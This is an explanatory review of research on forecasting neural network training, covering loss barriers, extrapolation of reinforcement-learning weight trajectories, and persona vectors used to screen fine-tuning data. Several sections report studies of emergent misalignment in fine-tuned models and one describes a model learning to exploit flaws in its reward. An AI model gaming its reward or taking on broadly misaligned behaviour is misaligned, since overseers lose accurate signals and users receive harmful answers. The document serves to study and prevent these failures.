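The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss above the level interpolated between the two final losses. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues used this comparison in 2020 to find when a training run becomes stable. They copied standard image classifiers after an early part of training, then trained the copies on the data in different orders. The copies stayed connected.

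Two networks can work the same way even if there is a barrier between them. In the earlier network f = abx, with a target output of x and a loss of (1 − ab)², the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss and compute the same function. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the loss is 1. This kind of barrier is common between independent runs, which can end with different signs or orderings of their neurons. It is less likely after a fork. If both copies start from (0.1, 0.1), they will normally end at (1, 1).

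The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the mechanisms match either. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, and so does every point between them. But one network relies entirely on x₁ and the other on x₂, so they will disagree when the inputs differ. To detect this, researchers have to test the copies on data where the inputs differ.

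### Blocking a mechanism while it forms

A fork is most informative when it changes the mechanism itself. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues cite, trained masked language models with a penalty in the loss that suppressed attention patterns that follow grammar. Models that could not form these patterns failed to develop normal grammatical abilities, but briefly suppressing the patterns improved the final model. This benefit suggests that the patterns compete with other useful things the model could be learning. It is stronger evidence than a delay alone would be, because any penalty might slow learning.

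*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a similar approach to study emergent misalignment. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a system prompt (standing instructions) that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. SVD of these differences gave four directions for each of four subjects, and the directions for different subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance.

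Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations at every step.

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed from activations during training | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed from activations during training | 27.5% |

The control removes the same number of random directions but doesn't match how much of the activations lie along them, so removing the persona directions may simply have disturbed the model more. The model's score for giving bad advice in the narrow subject also fell from 0.90 to zero, so it lost the behaviour it was trained on. Nadaf derived that score from the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes all the answers safer will lower it. The experiment therefore shows how to prevent this misalignment, but not how to do so while keeping the narrow behaviour.

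Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned cut its misalignment by only 36%, so they matter more while the behaviour forms than afterwards. Where the intervention is made also matters. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the same directions, 26.6% of responses were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. In Honarvar's small transformers, blocking weight movement along directions taken from the weights' own trajectory did prevent learning. Directions found in activations may therefore be the wrong ones to block in the weights.

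Drake and Eberstadt had made misalignment worse by subtracting a misalignment direction during training. The two results are compatible because the operations differ. If researchers subtract 3 units from an activation, the weights can learn to add 3 units back, and those units remain when the subtraction stops. Removing the whole component sets it to zero whatever the weights do, so increasing it doesn't lower the training loss.

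### Is reinforcement learning a straight line?

The most ambitious forecasts concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing time, so predicting the end of a run from its beginning would be useful.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They applied SVD to the change in each weight matrix, kept only the strongest singular direction and rescaled it to the size of the full change. Across models with 7 to 32 billion weights, this rank-1 change recovered an average of 99% of the trained model's accuracy. This percentage compares total accuracies, so the share of the *gain* recovered can be lower. If training raises a score from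 50% to 75%, a model that scores 74.25% has 99% of the accuracy but 97% of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which train a model on worked answers, needed many more directions.

Their method, AlphaRL, uses early checkpoints to predict the final rank-1 change. The table shows average scores on six tests for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | Forecast from that point | Full training | Share of remaining gain |
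|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 47% |

The forecasts made from only 10% of training recovered between 33% and 46% of the remaining gain. As described, the method also fits each checkpoint's update to that checkpoint's accuracy relative to the fully trained model, a number nobody would have partway through a new run.

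Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used a different kind of rank-1 approximation. For each weight matrix, they flattened every checkpoint into a row, subtracted the starting weights and applied SVD to the whole series. The leading component is a fixed pattern of change for the whole matrix, which can have any rank as a matrix. Their method, RELEX, fits a straight line to the component's amplitude over time and extends the line forward.

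The evidence that these paths are nearly straight is weaker than it looks, because a random walk gives similar numbers. In one typical matrix, the leading component held 81% of the variance in the top five. A random walk's leading component would hold 84% if the mean position were not subtracted. The amplitude of that component would follow the first quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. Wei and colleagues report R² values above 0.98 for most matrices.

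Extrapolation is a much better test, because the past steps of a random walk don't predict its future ones. The next table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when RELEX used only the first 75 steps.

| Model | Before training | Forecast for step 100 | Forecast for step 500 | Real training, 500 steps | Forecast for step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 67.8% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 68.4% |
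| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 88.5% | 50.4% |

RELEX's forecasts for step 500 recover 90% to 100% of the gain from real training. Its forecasts for step 100, just beyond the observed steps, already recover 67% to 84%, so RELEX had to predict only the slower improvement that followed. By step 1,000, the extrapolated 8B model is much worse than the model before any training.

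More data doesn't always help. Lengthening the window from 75 to 125 steps raised the 8B model's score at step 1,000 to 85.6% but lowered the 4B model's to 50.9%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the window must be chosen separately for each model. In a new run, researchers would need a way to choose it before they could check the forecasts.

The success also doesn't depend much on finding a special direction. Extrapolating linearly from the raw weights at two checkpoints gave 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2% on MATH with 15% to 20% of the training steps, at most three points below RELEX. Using a single component seems to remove some noise, but most of the predictive value comes from the steady drift of the weights.

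### Why the weights might drift steadily

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this drift for each weight. In their main run, more than 70% of the weights fitted a straight line with an R² above 0.7, and R² was typically near 0.8. With supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the median R² was 0.43. A random walk without drift averages about 0.44, so by this measure only the reinforcement learning run moved more steadily than a random walk. They found similar linearity in 13 settings, which included Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion weights and several training algorithms.

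Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to noisy rewards. A correct step in a solution gets no credit if a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and a wrong step gets credit if the model recovers. Over many attempts, only frequent patterns are reinforced consistently. To test this explanation, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, which raised the median R² to 0.58, though more noise eventually lowered it. The result supports their explanation, but 0.58 is well short of 0.8, so noise may be only part of the cause.

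Their own extrapolations from two checkpoints also failed when extended too far. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked at a forecast for about step 900 and then fell. A small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error as the distance grows, so they alternated short periods of real training with longer jumps. With 20 real steps before each jump of 100, the model passed 38% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. To reach 40%, the best schedule needed 900 real steps and saved only about a third of the training.

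Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found instead that straight lines often predict the path poorly. They fitted lines to the leading singular direction of each matrix's update over ten checkpoints and predicted the next five. For more than half of the updates in four models, R² was below zero, so a constant guess would have been more accurate. They therefore trained a small network to predict the curved paths, which saved about 37.5% of the computation.

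The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues measured how well a line fits the past path, while Chen and colleagues measured how well it predicts the next few points. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and later takes the values 10, 11 and 12, and the forecast was 12, 13 and 14. The forecast has the right slope and is at most 20% too high, yet its R² is −5 because its errors are large compared with the differences among the three real values. A model built from such forecasts might still perform well, but the negative scores do show that a line does not predict individual weights accurately.

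An early direction may also be least reliable when it matters most for safety. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared a normal run with one where the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the updates changed more in the run with reward hacking. A forecast that extends the early direction could therefore miss this change, though the change might serve as a warning.

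### Persona vectors and risky training data

A forecast made before training would be even more useful. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2025 using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. To find a trait's vector, they had a model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to avoid it, then took the difference between the average activations. They reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. The shift is therefore useful for monitoring, but researchers can measure it only once fine-tuning has begun.

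To predict the shift, they projected the training data onto the vector. For a question x with training answer y, the score is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, a is the average activation and y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. If v is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer gives (3, 2) and the model's own answer gives (1, 1), the score is 3.4 − 1.4 = 2. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on something it would already say changes little.

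In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested these scores by retraining. They mixed harmless and harmful examples in equal parts, removed the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights on the rest. The scores worked well for harmful opinions and bad medical advice. They were less reliable for mathematical mistakes, where the harmful effect appears in subjects far from that of the training data. A simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer sometimes failed entirely on these mistakes. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of each example were more reliable but took about eight times as long as the projection.

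On real data, the simpler version did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Training on everything raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples the filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The full dataset did little harm, so this is modest evidence that the filter would prevent a serious problem.

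In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a case where projection distinguished false training data from true data but did not predict how much misalignment the false data would cause. They taught Qwen3.6-27B 12 false facts about current events using two datasets. One came from telling a model to assert the falsehood, and the other from describing a world in which it was true. Both scored higher than matched true data on the vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and their scores were similar. Yet the instructed dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

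The difference seems to depend on whether the model comes to believe what it says. Across the facts taught by instruction, misalignment correlated at 0.96 with how strongly a truthfulness probe still favoured the true version after training. That measurement can't be used as a forecast because it is made after training. But in a separate experiment on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the model's disbelief in the answers *before* fine-tuning also predicted misalignment, with correlations above 0.8 in each subject. Checking what the model already believes may therefore catch some datasets that a list of persona vectors would miss.

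A direction that controls a behaviour can also fail to identify the data that produce it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that could raise misalignment to as much as 62% when used to steer a model. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did, so the format of the data mattered as well as its content.

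### From one run to another

Within a single run, the evidence for prediction is fairly good over moderate distances. RELEX estimates a direction and extends it, and its forecasts work until the errors grow too large. Nadaf found that the first gradient step's effect on each group of test questions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model's preference for misaligned answers to them had shifted by later checkpoints, up to step 375. But this mostly identified questions on which the model's preference was easy to shift. It did not predict which dataset was worse, since training on insecure code produced no more misaligned responses than training on the same code presented as teaching material.

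Predicting across random seeds is a separate problem, because two runs on the same data can learn different things. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the seed, some of their addition networks succeeded and others failed. To show that an early path predicts the outcome here, researchers would have to fit the predictor on some seeds and test it on others. The extrapolation methods don't do this, because they estimate a new direction for every run. Nadaf's intervention is better supported, since its effect held across three seeds with directions fixed in advance.

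Directions can carry over between models that share their pretraining. Three of the misaligned models Nadaf studied had learned from different kinds of bad advice. After what all fine-tuning has in common was removed, their shifts in activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished assistant. These directions lasted through most of training, so a monitor might not need a new direction at every stage.

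A direction in one model has no obvious counterpart in an unrelated model, because each has its own weights and activations. The evidence supports reusing only the procedure between such models. Steady drift appears in both Qwen and Llama models, and persona scores help select data for both, but researchers have to estimate the directions again for each model. Settings don't always transfer either. A longer window had opposite effects on RELEX's 4B and 8B models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which mapped how persona vectors for different traits interact in two models, leaves open whether such a map applies to other models or still holds after fine-tuning.
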